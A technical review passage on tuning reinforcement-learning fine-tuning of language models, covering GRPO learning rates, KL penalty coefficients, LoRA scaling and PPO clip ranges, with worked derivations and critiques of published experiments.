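The threshold can vary for the same model. With screenshots instead of text, the 4B model scored best at $10^{-5}$, although that gain could be chance. Near the threshold, the random seed can determine whether a rate helps or harms. On the last row's tasks, two runs at $10^{-5}$ with different seeds both started at 20% but ended at 14% and 38%.

The last row shows that GRPO can improve a model even at the lowest rate, $3\times10^{-6}$. At that rate it had no detectable effect on the original tasks but gained 12 to 18 points on ten others. The experimenters picked those ten because the supervised model succeeded more often on them when sampling than when decoding greedily. GRPO trains on sampled responses, so it had better behavior to learn from on these tasks. On the original tasks, sampling succeeded only 32% to 38% of the time, against 49% for greedy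 decoding.

This comparison suggests measuring the gap between sampled and greedy success before blaming the learning rate for a flat result. However, the tasks were chosen because greedy decoding did badly on them, so any change in the policy would likely appear to help somewhat, and the best gain of 22 points probably overstates the improvement somewhat.

### What the high rates damaged

The proposed mechanism is based on measurements of effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. In the last layers of the supervised 4B model, it was about 9. Training at $10^{-5}$ cut it to about 1, while training at $2\times10^{-5}$ raised it to about 14, even though the higher rate ruined the model completely.

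To find which weights were responsible for the lower scores, the experimenters restored one part of the network at a time to its values before GRPO and retested the model on tasks of medium difficulty. On these tasks, the supervised model scored 37% and the model trained at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ scored 11%. Restoring only the attention weights raised the score to 37%, and restoring only the feed-forward weights raised it to 40%. Restoring the embedding weights, which had changed the most, gave 14%. As a control, restoring random sets of weights gave 19% on average. For the model trained at $2\times10^{-5}$, restoring any single part recovered no more than 3%.

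The restoration test is decent evidence that the damage at the middle rate is in the attention and feed-forward layers, though each score comes from 35 episodes. The evidence linking the damage to effective rank is weaker. In the 8B model, effective rank fell to about 2 at rates of $8\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, but the most likely next token stayed the same in 78% and 95% of the states tested, respectively. Neither result explains why the threshold lies where it does.

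The models trained at $2\times10^{-5}$ ended slightly closer to their starting weights than those trained at $10^{-5}$. This fits the step-by-step account above, because GRPO without a KL penalty has no gradient once every response fails, so the weights soon stop moving.

Adding a KL penalty changed the outcome at the same learning rate. With β = 0.05, a run at $2\times10^{-5}$ matched the supervised model on all 55 episodes, although its weights had moved about twice as far as those of the runs that collapsed. The runs with a penalty kept the same most likely token in every state tested, but their next-token entropy rose from about 0.01 to between 4.9 and 7.7 nats, equivalent to an even choice among roughly 130 to 2,200 tokens. Greedy decoding hides this change because it always picks the most likely token, and answers sampled from the same policy would probably be much worse.

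### A steadier run or a more accurate one

Neither of these experiments shows much about the range of learning rates in which training stays stable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* examines this range using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and verifiable rewards, but its learning-rate test covers only PPO and compares $10^{-6}$ with a higher rate that it doesn't specify.

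The higher learning rate reached better accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and did so sooner. But its accuracy fluctuated more, and the policy's entropy fell faster, so the policy stopped exploring earlier. Accuracy improved slowly and steadily at the lower rate. The paper favors the lower rate for its smoother training, even though it was less accurate.

The better learning rate depends on how the developer will use the run. A developer who saves and tests checkpoints often can keep a good one from a noisy run, while one who uses the final checkpoint has more reason to want a smooth run. Picking the best of many noisy checkpoints also overstates the model's quality unless the developer confirms the result on a separate test set.

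The result is weak evidence for any particular learning rate. The paper does not report repeated seeds for this test, and even a modest difference between seeds could matter, since PPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 48.4% to 50.3% in the final benchmarks. It is also somewhat unclear which task the test used, because the learning-rate results are for GSM8K but the training section names Countdown, an arithmetic game, as the only source of reward.

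### Warmup and decay

A schedule changes the learning rate during the run. Warmup raises it from a low value to its peak over the first steps. This is done mainly because Adam estimates a gradient's typical size from the gradients so far, and after the first batch there is only one. The first step therefore moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate η, however small or noisy its gradient. InstructGPT's warmup started at a tenth of the peak and lasted 10 of the 500 iterations, after which the rate stayed constant.

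Decay lowers the learning rate later in training so that the last updates, which no later batch can correct, are small. Ouyang and colleagues used cosine decay, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, for their supervised stages but not for PPO. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* used cosine decay for PPO, with warmup over the first 3% of training. Neither paper compares its PPO schedule with an alternative.

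*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure* compares constant learning rates with a schedule, using additional runs with linear warmup over 15% of training followed by cosine decay to zero. With peak rates of $8\times10^{-6}$ and $1.5\times10^{-5}$, the policy's performance dipped and then recovered, whereas a constant rate of $10^{-5}$ had done lasting damage. With a peak of $2\times10^{-5}$, the policy was still worse than the supervised model, with results of 0% and 32.7%. None of the scheduled runs reliably improved on the supervised model.

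The schedule may be safer partly because its average rate is well below its peak. A schedule of this shape averages a little over half its peak, so a peak of $1.5\times10^{-5}$ gives an average of roughly $8\times10^{-6}$, which lies between the constant rates that did no harm and those that did. Isolating the effect of the shape would require comparing the schedule with a constant rate of the same average. The recovery after a dip suggests that timing matters too, because the policy could recover from early damage while the rate was falling. A fall in success during training is therefore not necessarily a reason to stop a run whose rate is about to drop.

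### Why LoRA runs use higher rates

LoRA adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$, to an original weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at small random values, so the model initially behaves as before. The learning rate applies to the entries of $A$ and $B$, and the change in $W$ is a scaled product of $B$ and $A$.

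A rough calculation shows why that calls for a higher rate. On the first step, Adam moves each entry of $B$ by about η. Each entry of $BA$ is then a sum of $r$ terms of size η times an entry of $A$, with mixed signs. For a layer 2,048 units wide, a common initialization gives $A$ entries of about 0.013. With $r=32$ and $\alpha=64$, a typical weight moves by

$$\frac{64}{32}\times\sqrt{32}\times0.013\,\eta\approx0.14\,\eta$$

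In full fine-tuning, a weight would move by about η on the first step. Matching that with LoRA would take roughly seven times the learning rate, or fourteen times with $\alpha=32$. These numbers are only illustrative. Changes to $A$ also start to matter as $B$ grows, and LoRA concentrates its change in a few directions, so equal movement of the weights need not have an equal effect on the output. Still, $\alpha$ and $r$ act partly as learning-rate multipliers, so a LoRA learning rate reported without them is hard to reuse.

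Published PPO settings do not isolate LoRA's effect on the learning rate. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with this rank and scaling at a rate of $10^{-5}$. That is above InstructGPT's limit for plain PPO, and the same rate damaged the 4B web agent, which was trained with GRPO without LoRA. But Ziegler and colleagues used $1.41\times10^{-5}$ on a smaller model without LoRA. Rewards, tasks and batch sizes also differ between these projects, so the higher rate may have little to do with LoRA. Isolating LoRA's effect would take a learning-rate sweep of both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same model, reward and data.

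### The rate or the KL divergence per update?

Several of these results are hard to explain by the learning rate alone. InstructGPT's policies tolerated higher rates when each step also included pretraining updates. At $2\times10^{-5}$, the web agent failed every episode without a KL penalty, but with the penalty it failed none of its usual episodes. Screenshots changed the learning rate threshold for the same model. These results fit the view that the harm depends on how much each update changes the output distribution, and that the learning rate is one of several factors controlling that change. None of these experiments tested this directly by holding the KL divergence per update constant while varying the learning rate, or the reverse.

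If that view is right, one could limit the change per update and let the step size follow. PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), did this. *Comparative Analysis* describes TRPO as maximizing the expected gain from an update while capping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, for example at 0.01. PPO replaced TRPO largely because TRPO needs second-order calculations, which require a lot of computation for large models.

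A cap on the average KL divergence also allows a much higher maximum, which was several orders of magnitude above the enforced average in earlier tests that the paper cites. This could matter for language models in particular, because an average over thousands of tokens can stay small while the policy changes completely at a few of them, and one wrong token can spoil a long calculation.

A rule that needs less compute adjusts the learning rate after each update, lowering it when the average KL divergence exceeds a target and raising it when the divergence falls short. Schulman and colleagues adjusted Adam's step size to a KL target in their experiments with simulated humanoids, but did not report a comparison with a fixed rate. The table of published settings lists no such rule for any of its fourteen language-model pipelines. The pipelines with a controller adjust β instead, based on total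 drift from the reference model, which can be small even when a single update is too large.

There is little evidence on whether KL-targeted learning rates help RLHF, and they are particularly risky with GRPO. When every response fails, the update barely changes the policy, so the measured divergence falls below its target and the rule raises the learning rate on a policy that has already collapsed. Anyone trying such a rule would want an upper limit on the rate and a check that some responses still earn a reward.

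## The KL penalty coefficient: fixed, adaptive or removed

Most developers fix the KL coefficient β for the whole run. Some use a controller to adjust it and keep the drift from the reference model near a target, and some set it to zero, mainly in runs with verifiable rewards. The penalized objective has an exact solution, which explains much of the disagreement between published values.

### The policy that maximizes the objective

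Consider a single prompt. The policy gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y)$, and the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must therefore equal the same number $\lambda$ for every response:

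$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)=\lambda$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and choosing $\lambda$ so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all responses. The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, give the same relation solved for the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, starts from that form.

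For any two responses $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely, the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, and no other responses are possible.

| β | Odds of the better response at the optimum | Its probability | Drift from the reference (nats) |
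|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% | 0.0003 |

On the usual reward-model scale, a reward gap of 0.1 means that a labeler would pick the better response only about 52.5% of the time, yet at β = 0.02 the optimal policy almost never produces the worse one.

The reward and β enter the solution only as the ratio $r/\beta$. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten, β = 0.2 gives the same policy that β = 0.02 gave before, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues collected new human labels during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. This made a stable reward scale particularly important, so they normalized the reward model's scores on the initial model's responses.

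Normalizing each batch separately can change the effective β during training. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* whitens rewards, rescaling each batch to a standard spread, and clips them at three standard deviations. If the policy's responses become more alike and the spread of scores halves, a given gap in the original score counts double, which weakens the penalty as much as halving β would. Clipping helps because the solution is exponential in the reward. With β = 0.1, a response that scores five points too high gets an extra factor of $e^{50}$, so a few outliers can determine the policy. The paper attributes some of its collapsed runs to long-tailed rewards combined with unclipped KL penalties.

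### Most runs stop well short of the optimum

A rough calculation shows how far away the optimum usually is. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts its mean up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its width unchanged, and the drift at the optimum comes to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

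so halving β quadruples it.

Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter summarization runs had a reward spread of about 1.7 and used β = 0.05. The formula puts their optimum near 580 nats, or about 11 nats per token for a 53-token summary. The two runs that degenerated had drifted about 50 and 85 nats. This suggests that the reward was still outweighing the penalty when those runs ended, but the 580-nat figure is not a forecast, because no summaries score high enough for the bell curve to hold that far out. An optimum at 10 nats would have required a β of about 0.38.

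In runs like these, β slows the drift, but the total drift depends as much on the learning rate and the number of steps. A β that works in a short run can therefore be too small in one ten times as long.

### Fixed β: two results that seem to conflict

Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's β from human ratings of responses on a seven-point scale. Raters gave low scores to models trained with β = 0 and β = 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The solution above explains the low scores at β = 2. With that setting, a full point of extra reward raises a response's odds by a factor of only 1.65, so the policy stays close to the supervised model it started from.

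The result at zero is more informative because these runs also mixed in pretraining updates, which restrain the policy too. Those updates preserve the model's general grasp of text but do nothing to keep its answers similar to the ones the reward model was trained on, so the penalty was evidently still needed. However, raising β did not restore the abilities that the models lost in training, which a later section covers.

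*SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that seems to contradict InstructGPT's. The study compared ordinary PPO with a variant whose reference model averages the weights of two supervised models, using Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. For each method, it used the β with the highest win rate, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo. Ordinary PPO did best at 0.2, but at 0.01, which is within InstructGPT's best range, it ended up producing gibberish.

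Both results can hold if the reward scales differ. Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores a gibberish answer 2 points above a good one, and the reference model is $e^{50}$ times less likely to produce the gibberish. At the optimum, the odds of gibberish against the good answer are $e^{2/\beta-50}$, so the two are equally likely at β = 0.04. The odds are $e^{-40}$ at β = 0.2, where the policy almost never produces the gibberish, and $e^{150}$ at β = 0.01, where it almost always produces it over the good answer. If another reward model makes the same mistake but its score differences are a fifth as large, the error is 0.4 points and the two answers are equally likely at β = 0.008. With that model, β = 0.01 is safe, because the odds of gibberish are $e^{-10}$.

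Other differences would also favor a larger β in *SALSA*. InstructGPT's pretraining updates helped limit policy drift, while the PPO runs in *SALSA* had only the KL penalty. InstructGPT also collected 512 responses per iteration, whereas *SALSA* lists a batch size of 8. Updates from so few responses are noisy, and random changes to the policy reduce fluency without increasing reward. A larger β would suppress some of those changes.

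The *SALSA* comparison also does not settle whether 0.2 was a good value or only a safe one. At its best β, ordinary PPO barely improved on the supervised model. With Llama2-7B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the judge preferred PPO's answer 58 times and the supervised model's 52 times, with 387 ties. On test prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for RLHF training, the count was 443 to 417 with 1,136 ties. A penalty strong enough to leave the policy almost unchanged would produce similar numbers. The paper's list of settings omits the grid of β values, so a better one may lie between 0.01 and 0.2. The only evidence of collapse is a single example response.

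With the averaged reference model, β = 0.01 worked best and the output stayed coherent. Chegini and colleagues take this as a sign that the averaged model sits in a better region, from which the policy can safely drift further. In support of this, the reward model scored such averages somewhat higher even before any reinforcement learning. Changing the reference model therefore moved the best β by a factor of twenty, with the same training data and base models.

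### Adaptive β

A controller avoids choosing β directly. The developer picks a target drift, and after each iteration the controller of Ziegler and colleagues computes

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Suppose the target is 8 nats, β is 0.1 and the policy has drifted 12 nats. The relative error is $(12-8)/8=0.5$, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the drift were 7 nats, the error would be −0.125 and β would fall to about 0.0988. At the maximum rate, β takes 35 iterations to double and 116 to grow tenfold. It can therefore correct slow drift over a couple of thousand iterations, but it can't rise fast enough to stop a policy from collapsing within ten.

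The controller was meant to make runs comparable, because the same β can give runs different drift, and a run that drifts further can score higher for that reason alone. Ziegler and colleagues showed this with a 124-million-parameter model and an artificial reward, the log odds that a sentiment classifier gives to a positive review. Runs with more room to drift scored higher and produced less natural text. To find out how many comparisons a reward model needs, they held every run to 8 nats of drift and averaged five seeds. Policies trained with 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained on the classifier directly.

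A KL target in nats also removes the dependence on reward scale. If the rewards are ten times larger, the controller settles on a β about ten times larger.

The drawback is that the controller pushes the KL up to the target as well as keeping it from going above. If the reward model has enough real information to justify only 3 nats of drift and the target is 8, the controller keeps lowering β until the policy drifts the other 5, probably toward whatever the reward model overrates. A fixed β lets the drift stop early if there is little to gain.

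Most of the later lists in the table of published settings use a fixed β without a stated reason. One likely reason is that developers can choose β directly by scanning values against human ratings, as Ouyang and colleagues did, whereas an adaptive controller would still require a scan to choose its KL target. A fixed β also keeps the objective the same throughout the run, so the penalized rewards at iterations 100 and 500 are comparable.

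*Baichuan 2* used a schedule instead, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.005. For a given reward, the exponent $r/\beta$ in the optimal policy would be forty times larger at the end of training than at the start. The schedule constrains the policy most strongly early in training, but it also weakens the penalty when the policy has moved furthest from the reward model's training data.

The controller is still used mostly in projects built on TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement-learning library. *SALSA*, one of these projects, calls its value of 0.2 an "initial" coefficient. If it used a controller as slow as the one in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, both 0.2 and 0.01 were starting values, though β probably stayed near them.

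### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

The same β can be stronger or weaker depending on where the code applies it. With standardized advantages, GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{group}}$ but leaves the penalty in the loss alone. That is equivalent to keeping the original reward and using a coefficient of

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\beta\,\sigma_{\text{group}}$$

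If rewards are 0 or 1 and half the group is correct, $\sigma_{\text{group}}$ is 0.5, so β = 0.001 acts like 0.0005. If only one response in eight is correct, it acts like 0.00033.

If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, any later rescaling affects both equally, so β keeps its meaning in reward points. A KL term in the reward can also penalize an early token for drift that it causes later in the response, whereas one in the loss penalizes each token only for its own drift. For example, an unusual opening may lead to a page of text that is unlikely under the reference model.

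Whether the code sums or averages the KL divergence over tokens can matter even more. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, so subtracting β times the per-token average from a single reward for the response effectively divides β by the response's length. For a 500-token response, a coefficient of 0.05 becomes 0.0001 per nat of total KL divergence.

Summing the KL penalty over tokens can favor shorter responses, because they can accumulate less divergence. Chegini and colleagues found that large β values were unusable with their averaged reference model because response length tended to fall to zero. An empty response has zero KL divergence, so it receives no penalty. Ordinary PPO should be less prone to this at the start of training, since the policy begins as a copy of the reference model and the KL divergence is already zero. With an averaged reference model,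 the penalty is positive from the first iteration.

KL targets need the same care. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* reports a controller that targets a mean of 6 nats per token. At that value, a typical sampled token could be about 400 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model ($e^6\approx 403$). A run that produced anything close to fluent text would stay far below the target, so the controller would lower β at every update. The intended target may well be 6 nats for a whole response, as it was for Ziegler and colleagues.

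### Removing the penalty with a learned reward

Rearranging the penalty separates its two jobs:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. Zheng and colleagues are referring to this term when they call the penalty an entropy bonus. The other term rewards text that the reference model finds likely. In Ziegler and colleagues' story-continuation tasks, this term was part of the task, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

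Çağatan and Akgün replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus alone and tried several coefficients. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summarization, largely following Huang and colleagues' recipe but with an algorithm that needs no value model. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three model sizes quickly overoptimized regardless of the entropy coefficient, while runs with a KL penalty were stable at that rate. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest model trained steadily and beat its supervised starting point. It did about as well with an entropy coefficient of zero, so small steps alone kept that model stable without any penalty. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at $5\times10^{-8}$ and never beat its starting point. Each configuration had only one seed, and the middle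 size did worse than both the smaller and larger models, so chance may account for some of the pattern.

The optimum under an entropy bonus is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, without the reference probability as a factor. In the earlier example, this removes the factor of $e^{-50}$ that kept the gibberish out, so the optimum favors gibberish whenever it is mistakenly scored above sensible text. Çağatan and Akgün describe the same problem. As the policy drifts, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back, but the entropy bonus grows when the policy's own text becomes less likely, so it doesn't pull the policy toward sensible writing.

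This and InstructGPT's poor ratings at β = 0 make a reasonable case for keeping the penalty when the reward comes from a learned model. A very low learning rate can sometimes replace the penalty, though results for the 2.8-billion-parameter model show that this is unreliable.

### Removing it with a verifiable reward

Removing the KL penalty (β = 0) is much easier to justify when a program checks the answers, because there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. It also leaves one fewer hyperparameter to tune and saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

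Another reason to remove the penalty is that learning to reason requires drift from the reference model. Suppose a model learns to write long, self-checking solutions and diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.1 nats per token. Over 4,000 tokens, that is 400 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 20 points for a reward that cannot exceed 1. At β = 0.001, it is 0.4 points, which is still a large share of the reward. DAPO, a GRPO variant from 2025, drops the penalty because long reasoning has to move far from the initial model anyway.

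The exact solution supports using a small penalty, however, because in principle such a penalty does not prevent the policy from learning to solve a problem. When the reward is 0 or 1, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ scales the probability of every correct response equally. For a small β, the optimal policy is therefore close to the reference model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy can solve it every time with a KL divergence of only $\log 1000\approx 6.9$ nats, which is a penalty of 0.007 points at β = 0.001.

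With β = 0, the policy can settle on one memorized solution or drift into text that people cannot read and still get full reward, as long as its final answer passes the check. A short run may leave little time for this, but small undirected changes add up, so the argument for some penalty gets stronger as runs get longer.

ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project that trained a small reasoning model for much longer than usual, kept a small KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. The penalty then limits only the drift since the last replacement, so the policy can still move a long way in total. DAPO started from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, while ProRL started from a model that could already reason at length, so drift could do it more harm. Both projects also changed other parts of the training recipe, so their results do not isolate the effect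 of the penalty.

The small web agents discussed under learning rate provide a more direct but not very informative comparison. The penalty prevented a collapse at the highest learning rate but left the policy's next-token probabilities nearly flat, and its β of 0.05 is fifty times the value in many recent GRPO runs. A fairer test would compare β = 0, 0.0001 and 0.001 over several seeds, at a learning rate that works and in runs long enough for drift to accumulate. It would measure the variety and readability of the solutions as well as their accuracy.

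## Clip range and asymmetric clipping

The clip range ε applies to each token's importance ratio ρ within a single iteration, and most pipelines set it to 0.2. Since 2025, some developers have raised only the upper limit, and others compute the ratio over a whole response, which requires a far smaller range.

### What clipping does to one token

PPO's objective takes the smaller of the plain and the clipped term, and for a given sign of the advantage $A$ it simplifies to

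$$A>0:\ \ A\cdot\min(\rho,\,1+\varepsilon)\qquad\qquad A<0:\ \ A\cdot\max(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon)$$

The table works this out for ε = 0.2 and advantages of +1 and −1.

| Advantage | Ratio | Contribution to the objective | Reward gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | pushes the token up |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | pushes the token up |
| +1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | zero |
| −1 | 1.4 | −1.4 | pushes the token down |
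| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | pushes the token down |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | zero |

The good token with a ratio of 0.7 and the bad token with a ratio of 1.4 moved in the wrong direction, so the objective keeps correcting them. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* writes clipping as a gate that multiplies a token's reward gradient by 1 or 0. The gate doesn't apply to GRPO's KL penalty, so the penalty still acts on a clipped token.

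When clipping does not zero a token's gradient, that gradient is $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi$, so the ratio $\rho$ acts as a weight. This weight cannot exceed 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, but it has no upper limit when the advantage is negative. A token with a negative advantage that has become five times as likely therefore gets five times the weight it would have at $\rho = 1$.

Clipping removes only the incentive to go further, so the ratio can still overshoot the clip range. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with a ratio of 1.19 still gets its full gradient and can land at 1.5 after the next optimizer step. Its own reward gradient is then zero, so the clipped objective doesn't bring the ratio back, but updates for other tokens change the same weights and can carry it further. Adam also averages recent gradients, so part of the earlier push continues for several steps.

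If the same code computes the old and new probabilities, every ratio starts at 1 on a fresh batch, so the clip cannot take effect on the first step. But rollouts usually come from a separate, faster inference engine with different rounding. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to recompute the old probabilities with the training code.

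### The case for a higher upper limit

The best-known argument for an asymmetric range comes from *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition math. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a positive-advantage token once it reaches 1.2 times its starting value. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the objective keeps rewarding increases all the way to 1. The same is true of every positive-advantage token that starts above about 0.83.

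Rare tokens also reach their clipping limit sooner. If an update adds 0.2 to a token's logit, a token with probability 0.01 rises to about 0.0122, which is past the limit, while a token with probability 0.9 rises to about 0.917, a gain of less than 2%.

Under GRPO, every token in a correct response gets the same positive advantage. After a few steps on the batch, the low-probability tokens in that response have reached the upper clip bound, while the high-probability tokens are still rising. Because probabilities sum to 1, this further rise lowers the probability of the alternatives. Over many iterations, the policy concentrates on a few ways of answering. In *DAPO*'s early runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly and some groups contained nearly identical responses.

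Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 moves the rare token's probability ceiling from 0.012 to 0.0128. This small difference compounds because each iteration starts from the new policy. If every iteration lifted the token exactly to its ceiling, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 iterations at 0.2 and 16 at 0.28.

A symmetric clip range of 0.2 has an asymmetric effect. One full increase and one full decrease multiply a token's probability by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so a token pushed up as often as down slowly loses probability. An upper limit of 0.25 would make the two cancel. *DAPO* uses 0.28, slightly above that, and keeps the lower limit at 0.2 on the grounds that widening it would drive tokens toward zero probability.

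Raising the upper limit much further also lets the policy learn mistakes faster. Rare tokens include mistakes as well as good ideas, and GRPO reinforces a mistake whenever the final answer happens to be right.

### What DAPO's ablation found

*DAPO* added its techniques one at a time and tested each version on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, averaging scores over 32 attempts per problem.

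| Version (each adds to the one above) | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Leave responses cut off by the length limit out of the loss | 36 |
| Raise the upper clip limit to 0.28 | 38 |
| Penalize responses gradually as they near the length limit | 41 |
| Weight every token equally in the loss | 42 |
| Replace prompts whose responses all succeed or all fail | 50 |

The higher limit added 2 points out of a total gain of 20. Two points is a little over half a problem, and with 960 attempts behind each score, sampling error alone is up to about 1.6 points, not counting differences between training runs. The table also shows the effect at only one place in the sequence, and the same change might do more or less on top of the complete recipe.

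The evidence that a higher upper limit preserves variety is somewhat better. Entropy stayed higher with the raised limit, and the tokens that reached it had an average probability below 0.2, which fits the argument about rare tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a matching asymmetry in its title. A higher limit may not be enough, however. Verma, whose search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30, titled a chapter "Clip-Higher Alone Isn't Enough" and switched to another method of controlling entropy.

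### How often the clip takes effect

The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose gradient is zero because of the clip. Some training code instead counts every token outside the clip range, including those whose probability moved in the wrong direction and that still have a gradient, so the reported value can differ between libraries.

In RLHF with learned rewards, the clip fraction seems to be low. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time per batch across all its datasets and base models. Removing both policy and value clipping from PPO did not meaningfully change the reward curves. When the importance ratio was also removed, which reduces PPO to plain policy gradient, the reward rose slightly if anything. The paper concludes that the policy changes slowly enough between iterations that each batch stays close to on-policy. In Schulman and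 colleagues' robot tasks, by contrast, removing clipping severely hurt performance.

The only count among these long-response studies suggests that GRPO clips few tokens in long reasoning runs. Zheng and colleagues found that their own method, GSPO, clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO. No share can exceed 100%, so GRPO's must have been around 1% or less. By contrast, *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) states, as background, that token ratios vary so much over long responses that the clip takes effect frequently.

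A clip fraction of 1% can still matter. At most positions in a long solution, the next token is nearly certain and its probability ratio stays close to 1. In a 4,000-token response, 1% is 40 tokens, and *DAPO*'s measurement suggests that these are mostly the unlikely choices where solutions diverge. A low clip fraction is therefore good evidence that training stability doesn't depend on ε, but weaker evidence that ε has no effect on the variety of solutions.

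Few studies vary the clip range directly. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, clipped the probability ratio at 0.2 below and 0.28 above 1 for their small web agents. Changing the range barely affected success, and clipping did not prevent collapse at high learning rates.

### A range of 0.0001

A very small clip range did not replace the KL penalty in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, which used an entropy bonus instead of the penalty. Clipping is meant to limit each update, so they cut the range from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-4}$ for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The policy still drifted further with each update and eventually overoptimized.

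They also found that the KL divergence between consecutive policies stayed bounded in runs with a KL penalty but kept growing in runs with the entropy bonus, so they attribute the failure to the objective rather than PPO's update rule. The same failure occurred at all six entropy coefficients, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The result makes sense given how the clip works. The clip doesn't affect the first step on each batch, and even with a range of $10^{-4}$, later steps still include every token whose probability has moved the wrong way. Because Adam rescales gradients, zeroing most tokens' gradients shrinks the steps less than one would expect. Small updates in a consistent direction add up over many batches.

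### When the range matters

The ratio at the last step on a batch reflects all the earlier steps on that batch. To reach the upper limit at ε = 0.2, a token's log probability has to rise by $\log 1.2\approx0.18$. With four steps per batch, the three before the last must each add about 0.06 on average. *DAPO* took sixteen steps per batch, so an average of 0.012 per step is enough. The learning rate affects how much each step adds, so the effects of more passes and a higher learning rate multiply.

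When samples are stale, clipping can affect even the first optimizer step on a batch. Some systems generate rollouts continuously on separate machines, and the policy may have changed several times before the optimizer uses them. The ratios are then already spread around 1, so the clip can remove the gradient from some tokens. Tokens with negative advantage that have become more likely since they were sampled get the unbounded weights described above.

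*Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods such as SAPO, which reduce the influence of large ratios smoothly instead of cutting the gradient to zero as a hard cutoff does, as more robust on stale data.

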